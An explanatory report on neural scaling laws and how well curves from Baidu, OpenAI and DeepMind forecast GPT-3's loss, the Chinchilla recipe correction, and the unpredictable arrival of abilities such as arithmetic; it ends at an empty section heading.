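# Did scaling laws foresee the 2020 to 2022 jump in language and image generation, and who acted on them?

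## What is a scaling law, and what happened between 2020 and 2022?

A neural scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the computing power used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that the error falls along regular curves as networks grow, and they extended those curves to networks that nobody had built yet. Over the next two or three years, programs that write text and draw pictures went from research demonstrations to products that anyone could use. Whether the curves predicted that change depends a good deal on what they measure.

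### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The language models discussed here take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its collection of web pages averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. To write, the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train the model, engineers run it over existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust its internal numbers so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. The San Francisco company OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 this way to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

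Loss is the average error of such predictions on text the model has not seen. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats. If it gave one twentieth, the loss is 3.0, and if it gave a probability of one, the loss is zero. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 every time. An average loss of 3 nats is therefore equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 nats to choosing among about 7.

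Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented its successor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues use a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second. The example takes about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on the same machine.

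### Why the lines look straight

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Take an invented family of models whose loss starts at 4 nats and falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. (The real rate for language was close to this; the fit by Kaplan and colleagues implies about 11%.)

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats) | Logarithm of compute (base 10) | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
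|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 2 | 0.511 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3 | 0.465 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 4 | 0.419 |

On ordinary axes, the first two columns make a curve that drops and then seems to flatten. The last two columns make a straight line, because each step of 1 to the right comes with a drop of about 0.046. If $L = kC^{-a}$, then $\log L = \log k - a \log C$, which is a line with slope $-a$. Much of the appeal of these curves as forecasts is that a straight line is easy to extend.

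The straight line makes it easy to miss how quickly the required compute grows. Each further 10% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute. If the loss instead falls by equal amounts in nats, the multiplier rises with each step. Going from 4.0 to 3.6 multiplies the compute by 10, going from 3.6 to 3.2 multiplies it by another 13, and the next three steps of the same size multiply it by 19, 29 and 54. Halving the loss takes nearly 4 million times the original compute.

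The line also cannot continue forever. Even a perfect model cannot fully predict a text, so loss has a floor, and the points must bend away from the line as they near it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) add a constant for the floor to their fits and find that leaving it out can shrink the estimated exponent by more than half. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend among their models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. They also found that size, data and compute have to grow together, because a model that keeps growing on a fixed amount of text soon runs into diminishing returns.

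The word "law" also overstates how well the pattern was understood. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are like. But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, and nobody had derived the scaling law from a theory. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without one, it is hard to tell when to trust the fits. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. A popular idea is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the text itself, such as the way a few words are very common and most are rare. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small networks on random walks across random graphs, which contain no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law. So the popular idea cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone who extended the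 line in 2020 was relying on a pattern that had held over some seven orders of magnitude but had no known mechanism.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making simple neural networks much larger and training them on more data is enough to produce broad and eventually human-level ability. Gwern, a prominent advocate, distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, one simple design produces more sophisticated behaviour as it grows. In the weak version, researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part, and can then scale that part up.

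Even the weak version goes far beyond a scaling law, which predicts only a model's loss. To get from the law to the strong hypothesis, one has to assume that the trend continues well past the largest model yet trained, and that lower loss brings capabilities a user would recognise, such as translation or arithmetic. One also has to assume that these capabilities are broad rather than patchy, and that the loss at which they match a person's can be reached with the chips, money and text that exist. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* lists the continued fall of the loss as only the first step in the enthusiasts' argument. It forecast that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that these models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

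Gwern argues that a model must gain new abilities to keep lowering its loss. Early in training, it improves by learning simple regularities, such as that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes about every five characters. Then it learns spelling, and after that which words tend to appear together. Once those gains run out, avoiding the remaining errors takes some grasp of the subject. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is about 0.7 nats). Gwern therefore considers the last small reductions in loss the valuable ones, since only a model that keeps track of people, causes and events can achieve them.

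Gwern admits to having long found this argument too neat. The subtle lessons might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists. Or a network might keep learning facts and surface patterns, with its loss falling steadily, without ever learning to reason. In that second case, the scaling law would hold but the scaling hypothesis would be false. Kaplan and colleagues claimed only the law, and left to later work the question of whether lower loss would mean better performance on language tasks.

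### The releases

Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, when GPT-2 was almost a year old. The other systems came afterwards.

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published the GPT-3 paper.
- 5 January 2021: OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) introduced a 12-billion-parameter model that turns captions into pictures.
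- 4 April 2022: Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced Google's language model with 540 billion parameters.
- 6 April 2022: OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, as Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported that day.
- May 2022: Google researchers described Imagen, whose pictures human raters preferred to DALL-E 2's, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022).
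- 22 August 2022: the company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public, a date that the programmer Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, recorded a week later.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), a page on History.com.

### From 2019 to the end of 2022

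In February 2019 GPT-2 held the record on many language-modelling tests, but OpenAI worried about misuse, so it withheld the full model from the public and released a much smaller one. People with access to the full model typed an opening and received a continuation. OpenAI said it took a few tries to get a good one. About half the samples were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. The text repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. Brown and colleagues note that GPT-2 scored 4% on one standard set of plain questions.

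GPT-3 brought few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. A user could type some English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get its translation. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls this behaviour surprising and says it was mostly absent in GPT-2. Two years later PaLM, with eight worked examples in its prompt, solved 58% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Narang and Chowdhery report that children aged nine to twelve average 60%.

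By December 2022, anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT for free and challenge its answers. In one sample conversation that OpenAI (2022) published at launch, a programmer pastes in faulty code, and ChatGPT asks for more context and then suggests a fix. In another, a user asks about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT replies that Columbus died in 1506, while the related model InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT still produced fluent nonsense at times, and rewording a question slightly could change whether it answered correctly.

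Some of this improvement came from further training rather than scale. ChatGPT began as a large model that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then trained it further on conversations that people had written and on people's rankings of its answers. The 2020 curves describe next-token prediction, so they do not cover that second stage.

The starting point is harder to fix for images. Researchers had been building text-to-image programs since 2016, and it seems fair to assume that no one in 2019 had anything better than the first DALL-E, from January 2021. Kahn writes that it could draw only in a cartoonish style, often against a plain background. OpenAI found that as captions named more objects, the model began to confuse which colour belonged to which. Fifteen months later, DALL-E 2 produced images of photographic quality, with shadows, reflections and complicated backgrounds. OpenAI's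 *DALL·E 2* reports that evaluators preferred the new system to the first 88.8% of the time for photorealism but only 71.7% of the time for matching the caption, which suggests that looks improved more than accuracy. As an example of the remaining errors, Kahn writes that DALL-E 2, when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one, sometimes put the blue cube on top.

At first only a screened group of testers could use DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so anyone with a good graphics card could run it at home. Willison describes a user who gave Stable Diffusion a few lines of description and a crude, flat-coloured sketch of grey blocks under a dome in a yellow desert. The program returned a detailed picture of a futuristic city with the same composition.

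### Projected, credited, heeded

This report uses three tests to separate the different meanings of "who saw this coming". A result was projected if a published curve implied it, credited if people believed that projection, and heeded if an organisation changed its spending, staff, products or rules because of the projection.

A result can pass the first test and fail the others for ordinary reasons. Only people who read a technical paper see its curve, and they may suspect that the trend will break at the next model size. The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare and much scoffing", as Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, though he is a partisan describing the other side's reaction. People who believe a projection may still be unable to act on it. A university group may lack the money to train the next model, and a ministry may have nobody whose job it is to respond.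 The word "because" also matters, since a company that bought chips for its search engine and later found them useful for language models was not acting on a projection.

The first test also needs care, because the launch of a product like ChatGPT reflects the underlying model's loss, its capabilities, and public demand for it. A loss curve can imply the loss, but it doesn't determine the capabilities and has no bearing on demand. In a later post, Willison quotes an account of a betting pool among OpenAI employees on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days.

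## Did the language projections come true?

GPT-3's loss was within about 3% of a curve that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published four months earlier. Their paper also gave advice on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text, but that advice was badly wrong. Two other groups had already published such curves since 2017, and one of them had reached the opposite conclusion about how much text a larger model needs.

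### Baidu, 2017 and 2019

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu used about 50 years' worth of graphics-processor time to measure how error falls as training data grows. They tested leading network designs for translation, text prediction, image labelling and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the last, and searched for the network size that did best on each subset. For word prediction, the subsets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a standard collection of about a billion words.

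The errors fit a power law, $\varepsilon = \alpha D^{\beta}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and $\beta$ is a negative exponent. The closer $\beta$ is to zero, the less extra data helps.

| Task | Exponent | Drop in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% |
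| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image labelling | −0.309 | 51% |

Existing theory suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that ten times the data would remove 68% or 90% of the error. None of the exponents in the table came close, and those for language were the furthest off. A looser test of image labelling, which required only that the right label be among the network's top five guesses, did reach −0.488. Anyone who read these results in 2017 could see that better language models were attainable but would be very expensive.

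Changing the network's design moved the line up or down but barely changed its slope. Two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly the same exponent. So a better design brings a one-time improvement, while more data keeps improving results at the same slow rate.

Networks trained on the largest pieces of data came out above the line until the researchers retuned the batch size (how much text the network processes between adjustments) and the learning rate (how big each adjustment is). Hestness and colleagues recommended treating any departure from the line as a likely sign of a deeper problem with the data, the design or the tuning. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the law hard to refute, because a forecaster can blame any miss on the training run.

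Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the curves to calculate the data and model size needed to reach an error level that experts would like. The best word-prediction model they considered had a loss of 3.37 nats per word, and their target was 2.48, which is close to estimates of how unpredictable English inherently is. They projected that reaching it would take 100 times the data, or 77 billion words, and a model 23 times larger, with 23.8 billion parameters. A single high-end chip would need 84 years for one pass through that much text. They estimated that a leaner design and 2,048 chips would cut this to about a week.

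GPT-3 appeared the next year with seven times as many parameters. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 214 billion words if 1.4 tokens make a word. At the same rate, its loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.4 nats per word, which is roughly Baidu's target. The test texts and vocabularies differ too much to say that the projection came true, and GPT-3 used a newer kind of network. Still, before OpenAI's laws came out, Baidu had published a curve showing that a very large budget could achieve a loss of about this size, though it did not build the model.

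### A formula for size and data together

Baidu's error curves had only data on the horizontal axis. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted data and model size jointly. With $N$ for the number of parameters, the core of their formula is

$$\varepsilon(N, D) = aD^{-\alpha} + bN^{-\beta} + c.$$

The $D$ term is the error that comes from having too little data, the $N$ term is the error from having too small a model, and $c$ is the floor. More data cannot reduce the $N$ term, and a larger model cannot reduce the $D$ term. (The full version adds a correction for networks so small that they can only guess.)

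The team used six collections of images and three of text. To test the formula's forecasts, they fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors of larger models. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the predictions were off by 4.5% on average. In a similar test on Wikipedia articles, they were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

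Rosenfeld and colleagues presented this as a way to answer practical questions, such as how big a model must be to reach a given error. They also worked out which mix of size and data needs the least compute, and found that it keeps $D^{\alpha}$ in fixed proportion to $N^{\beta}$. If the two exponents are similar, data and parameters should grow at about the same rate. That turned out to be right for large language models, but nobody could have been confident of it in 2019. The largest language model in the study had 41 million parameters, GPT-3 had about 4,000 times as many, and the researchers made no forecast for anything that big.

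### OpenAI's laws and where they had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues covered a much wider range. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages. They found three laws for the loss $L$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

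The size law applies when the model has all the data and training time it can use. The data law applies to a large model with limited text. The compute law, with $C$ in petaflop/s-days, applies when one splits a fixed amount of compute optimally. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling the compute by a little over 3%. The network's shape hardly mattered. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

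They also worked out how best to split compute between model size and training text. As compute $C$ grows, the number of parameters should grow as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much text. They reasoned that large models learn more from each token, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." The most efficient approach was to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

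Kaplan and colleagues noted that their laws contradict each other if extended far enough. Under the recommended split, the amount of text grows slowly, so the lowest loss the data law allows falls only as $C^{-0.03}$, while the loss predicted by the compute law falls as $C^{-0.05}$. Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to break down at that point or sooner. They also guessed that 1.7 nats might be close to the true unpredictability of text, in which case no model would get much below it.

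In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its law was expected to break down as "many orders of magnitude away". By May, OpenAI had published GPT-3, which used more than a third of the compute estimated for that point. Given the margin of error in that estimate, GPT-3 tested the law in a region where it might already have failed.

### The test case

Brown and colleagues trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They credit Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving.

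Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. A curve that OpenAI had published before GPT-3, $(3.1\times10^8/C)^{0.050}$, where $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days, gives a projected loss of 1.76 nats per token. The GPT-3 paper draws its own curve alongside the new results, $2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$, which gives 1.73. Only the 1.76 is a forecast, because the second curve was published together with the results it describes.

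There is a fair worry about hindsight here, since the January paper contains several formulas and one could pick whichever did best. Here is what they give for GPT-3:

| Curve | Published | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute law | January 2020 | 1.76 |
| Compute law, after adjusting GPT-3's compute for its batch size | January 2020 | 1.78 |
| Law for model size and number of training steps | January 2020 | 1.77 |
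| Compute law fitted to unadjusted compute | January 2020 | 1.61 |
| Curve drawn with the GPT-3 results | May 2020 | 1.73 |

The adjustment for batch size matters because the compute law assumes small, efficient batches, and GPT-3 used batches of 3.2 million tokens. The January paper's correction implies that this wasted about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, so the strict forecast is 1.78. The forecast of 1.61 is the only one that missed badly, and Kaplan and colleagues had said in advance not to use that version for predictions.

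An error of 0.03 to 0.05 nats is small. The size law gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, and someone who expected larger models to do no better than that would have been wrong by nearly 0.6 nats, more than ten times as much.

The exact size of the gap means little, though, because the curves describe different test texts. The January laws describe web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3 learned from a broader mixture, mostly a filtered crawl of the web, with some books and Wikipedia. It could also use up to 2,048 tokens of context rather than 1,024, which makes the later tokens easier to predict. The choice of text can even change which of two models has the lower loss. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the laboratory DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, compared its losses with GPT-3's. GPT-3's loss was 8% lower on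 one collection of web pages, but Gopher's was 11% lower on a collection of books. With differences this large between texts, a gap of 2 or 3% could be due to chance.

The slope is better evidence. As projected, the compute trend continued to GPT-3's size. Brown and colleagues extended it by two more orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from a power law. Their exponent was 0.048, close to the 0.050 from January.

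### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73 nats. In some accounts, it halved. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, for example, puts GPT-2 at about 3.3 and GPT-3 at about 1.73, but the 3.3 seems to be in bits and the 1.73 in nats. GPT-2's uncertainty on web text was about that of a choice among 10 equally likely tokens, which is 3.32 bits ($2^{3.32} = 10$) or 2.30 nats ($e^{2.30} = 10$).

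A true halving of the loss would have been evidence against the compute law. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute, and the GPT-3 runs extended the range of compute by only about a hundredfold.

Brown and colleagues also report two tests that compare GPT-2 and GPT-3 directly. On a collection of old newspaper text, GPT-2 was as uncertain as someone choosing among 35.8 words and GPT-3 among 20.5, a 16% drop in loss. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, the choice narrowed from 8.6 words to 3.0, and the loss halved from 2.16 nats to 1.10. But LAMBADA is one narrow test, and the scaling laws describe the average loss over all tokens.

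### Too little text

After GPT-3, developers kept building larger models without training them on much more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. When DeepMind plotted loss against size, its models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay roughly on a straight line, but Gopher was noticeably off it. Gopher still fit the trend on one collection of books but was far off it on a set of summaries. *Scaling Language Models* leaves open whether Gopher needed more training or the power law fails at that size.

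In December 2021, sceptics could reasonably argue that the trend was ending, but one model's loss could not rule out a problem with the training run, which is the explanation Baidu's advice suggests.

DeepMind published the answer three months later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Its researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large needs twice as much text. They used these results to design Chinchilla, a model trained with the same amount of compute as Gopher.

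| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Operations (six per parameter per token) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Chinchilla. So Gopher probably fell short mostly because it was trained on too little text.

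The three groups had differed widely on how much more text a model ten times larger needs. Baidu's curves for word prediction imply about 28 times as much, OpenAI's recommended split 2.3 times, and DeepMind's rule 10 times. Baidu had asked a slightly different question, which was what size of model best fits a given amount of text with unlimited compute. But it had warned that data should grow faster than models, and Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement in their paper.

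GPT-3 itself was a compromise. Brown and colleagues cite the January analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual, but they did not go as far as it recommended. With GPT-3's compute, the options look roughly like this:

| | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recommended split | 300 to 500 billion | under 200 billion |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion |
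| DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion |

GPT-3 trained on less than half of the 410 billion tokens in OpenAI's filtered web crawl, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the choice. But a trillion tokens would have been about twice the size of OpenAI's whole text collection.

### Why the first recipe was wrong

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives one common explanation, that OpenAI relied on the early part of training runs, before the models had converged. The learning rate normally shrinks over a run, and the last small adjustments lower the loss. A model measured partway through a long schedule therefore has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. If this effect is larger for small budgets than for large ones, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

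Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out those in the table that stores the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. This makes little difference for a large model, but one of their small networks, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by their count and 7 million in all. Between that network and one with GPT-2's shape, the counted parameters grow about 3,750-fold, while the total grows only about 220-fold. A law based on the smaller count will therefore exaggerate how fast models should grow. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's results using OpenAI's counting method and small model sizes, they got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

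Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) took the more convincing route of training new models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, they first reproduced OpenAI's result and then removed possible causes until they matched DeepMind's. Three things mattered:

- OpenAI had left out the arithmetic in the network's final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. In the small network above, that layer takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as all the parameters OpenAI counted.
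- OpenAI raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. For a small model, that is a large part of a sensible training run.
- Models of different sizes need different optimiser settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size.

They also found that shrinking the learning rate was not essential, which counts against the explanation that training was unfinished. The final-layer problem overlaps with the one Pearce and Song identified, since both come from ignoring the vocabulary. Most of these errors mainly affect the smallest models, where a small error can tilt the fitted line enough to cause a large error when it is extended to large models.

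Diogo Almeida, who worked on language-model optimisation at OpenAI at the time, published a post in July 2026, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, calling the mistake a bug. Almeida admits missing it too and asks for a corrective note on the original paper. The paper did disclose some of the relevant choices. It specifies which parameters are counted and lists as a caveat that short training runs might work better with higher learning rates, which the team had not tried.

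DeepMind's paper also needed a correction. It had estimated the best split between model size and training data in three ways, one of which was to fit a single formula for loss as a function of both. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the experimental data from the published charts and found that the formula's reported numbers did not fit that data. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged a numerical error. With the error fixed, the formula agrees with the other two methods, which strengthens the case for the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

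### What the mistake cost

Anyone who followed the 2020 recipe paid twice. They got a worse model for their training budget, and then a larger one than they needed, which cost more every time somebody used it. The arithmetic needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Gopher needed about four times as much as Chinchilla for every word it wrote. On GPT-3's budget, the ratio between the model OpenAI built and the one DeepMind's rule suggests is about 3.4. (The 20-to-1 rule itself only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to go further and train a smaller model on even more text.)

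The loss forecast stayed accurate despite this mistake because loss depends only weakly on compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Even if they were far too optimistic and a bad split wasted half the compute, the loss would be only about 3.5% higher with an exponent of 0.050, though the waste would be expensive.

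The error in the recipe does not weaken the claim that the laws predicted GPT-3's loss. Better models were possible with the same compute than the ones OpenAI and DeepMind first built, so someone who believed the curve in 2020 would, if anything, have been too cautious.

The projections hold up less well over longer ranges. If developers had followed the recipe for another thousandfold increase in compute, models would have grown about 155-fold and their training text only about 6-fold. On this path, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so the projection would probably have failed. This contradiction was a clue that the recipe allowed too little text. If text instead grows as the square root of compute, as DeepMind's rule implies, the limit set by the data law falls as $C^{-0.048}$, almost exactly as fast as the compute law, and most of the contradiction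 disappears. The projected trend could continue past GPT-3 partly because DeepMind corrected the recipe.

DeepMind made that correction with the same method that had produced the mistake. Its researchers fitted curves to small models, projected the best design at a larger size, built it, and got the result they expected. OpenAI later used a similar method to predict the loss itself. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that the model had not trained on, using runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. The formula was a power law plus a constant for the lowest reachable loss, which the January 2020 laws had lacked, and the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results, but published it only afterwards, so outsiders could not have used it as a forecast. The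 report also says that power laws describe "properly-trained" models, so Gopher's results would not have counted against them.

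## Could anyone tell from the loss what the models would be able to do?

The loss gave only a rough idea of what the models would be able to do. By the end of 2020 one forecaster had worked out how average test scores should rise as the loss fell, and the next very large model scored close to that trend. But nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which size, and the loss curves did not cover the extra training that made ChatGPT easy to use.

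### Trivia, addition and reversed words

Very few of the tokens in the average loss are answers to arithmetic problems, so a model can get much better at arithmetic while its average loss barely changes. The average can also fall for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, such as better guesses at rare names.

Brown and colleagues gave the same tests to all eight of their models, so readers can trace each ability from the smallest model to the largest. Each prompt began with solved examples: 64 for trivia, 50 for addition and 100 for spelling words backwards.

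| Parameters | Trivia questions | Three-digit addition | Reversing a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 80.4% | 0.4% |

Trivia scores rose with each larger model. Extending the line through the sixth and seventh scores would have predicted about 81% for the largest model, which is nine or ten points too high but still a usable forecast.

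The same approach fails for addition. The first six models got less than 1% of the sums right, so extending their scores would predict about 1% for GPT-3, but it got 80%. GPT-3 was not copying sums from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched that text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, and many of the model's mistakes came from failing to carry a one.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model seemed equally unable to add numbers and to reverse words. The models learned to add within the next two sizes but never learned to reverse words, and nothing in the earlier scores distinguished the two tasks. Reversal is unusually hard for these models because they process text as tokens, which are often whole words, and so do not receive individual letters. The loss would not have distinguished the tasks either. On Brown and colleagues' curve, it falls by about 12% between 13 billion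 and 175 billion parameters. Over the same range, scores rose by 14 points on trivia and 72 on addition but did not rise on reversal.

Results were less regular on a test closer to everyday use, in which about 80 Americans per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 61% for the next, 68% for the one after that, and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Readers' accuracy fell overall as the models got larger, but it would have been hard to predict which model would first fool most readers.

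### The missing step

In an imagined interview written in 2020, even Gwern conceded knowing of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did. Gwern also did not know what a further 30% cut in the loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. Gwern thought the standard tests had missed much of what was new in GPT-3, since nothing in its scores would lead a reader to expect its jokes and poems.

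*larger language models may disappoint you*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist drafted in July 2021, argues that the scaling laws don't show how fast abilities arrive as the loss falls. It accepts that the loss will keep falling as models grow, that it may fall all the way to the floor, and that a model that predicted text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities. But the scaling laws matter a great deal if one more order of magnitude of compute makes a model noticeably smarter, and not at all if that takes a hundred orders of magnitude. Most of what people mean by intelligence might even depend on differences in loss just above the floor that are too small to measure.

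Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, so one feasible increase in scale had already improved the models. nostalgebraist doubted that the evidence showed this. A model's score on a prompted task depends both on whether it can do the task and on whether it can work out from the prompt which task to do. Larger models get better at both, but readers tend to credit the whole gain to greater ability at the task itself.

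The GPT-3 paper compared GPT-3's prompted scores with those of BERT-Large, an older Google language model that was about 500 times smaller and had received extra training on each task. On most tasks the two did about equally well. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed, nostalgebraist argued, or most of its extra size had added very little. In November 2021 nostalgebraist published the draft, warning that it no longer reflected all of the author's views and admitting to having overlooked a March 2021 paper describing a better way to draw out what GPT-style models know. That method had made them competitive with BERT models of similar size, but nostalgebraist knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

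The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3. BERT had to be trained separately for every task, while a GPT-3 user only had to type some examples, so most people could use GPT-3 but not BERT. nostalgebraist also wrongly predicted that larger models would mostly make existing strengths more reliable, that they would stay weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of them. PaLM's success at grade-school maths, nine months after the draft, was early evidence against this. Models have since gone far beyond school maths, though much more than scale contributed to that. But nostalgebraist's logical point was right, because the loss curve gave no reason to expect those maths scores from a model of PaLM's size.

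### A projection of test scores

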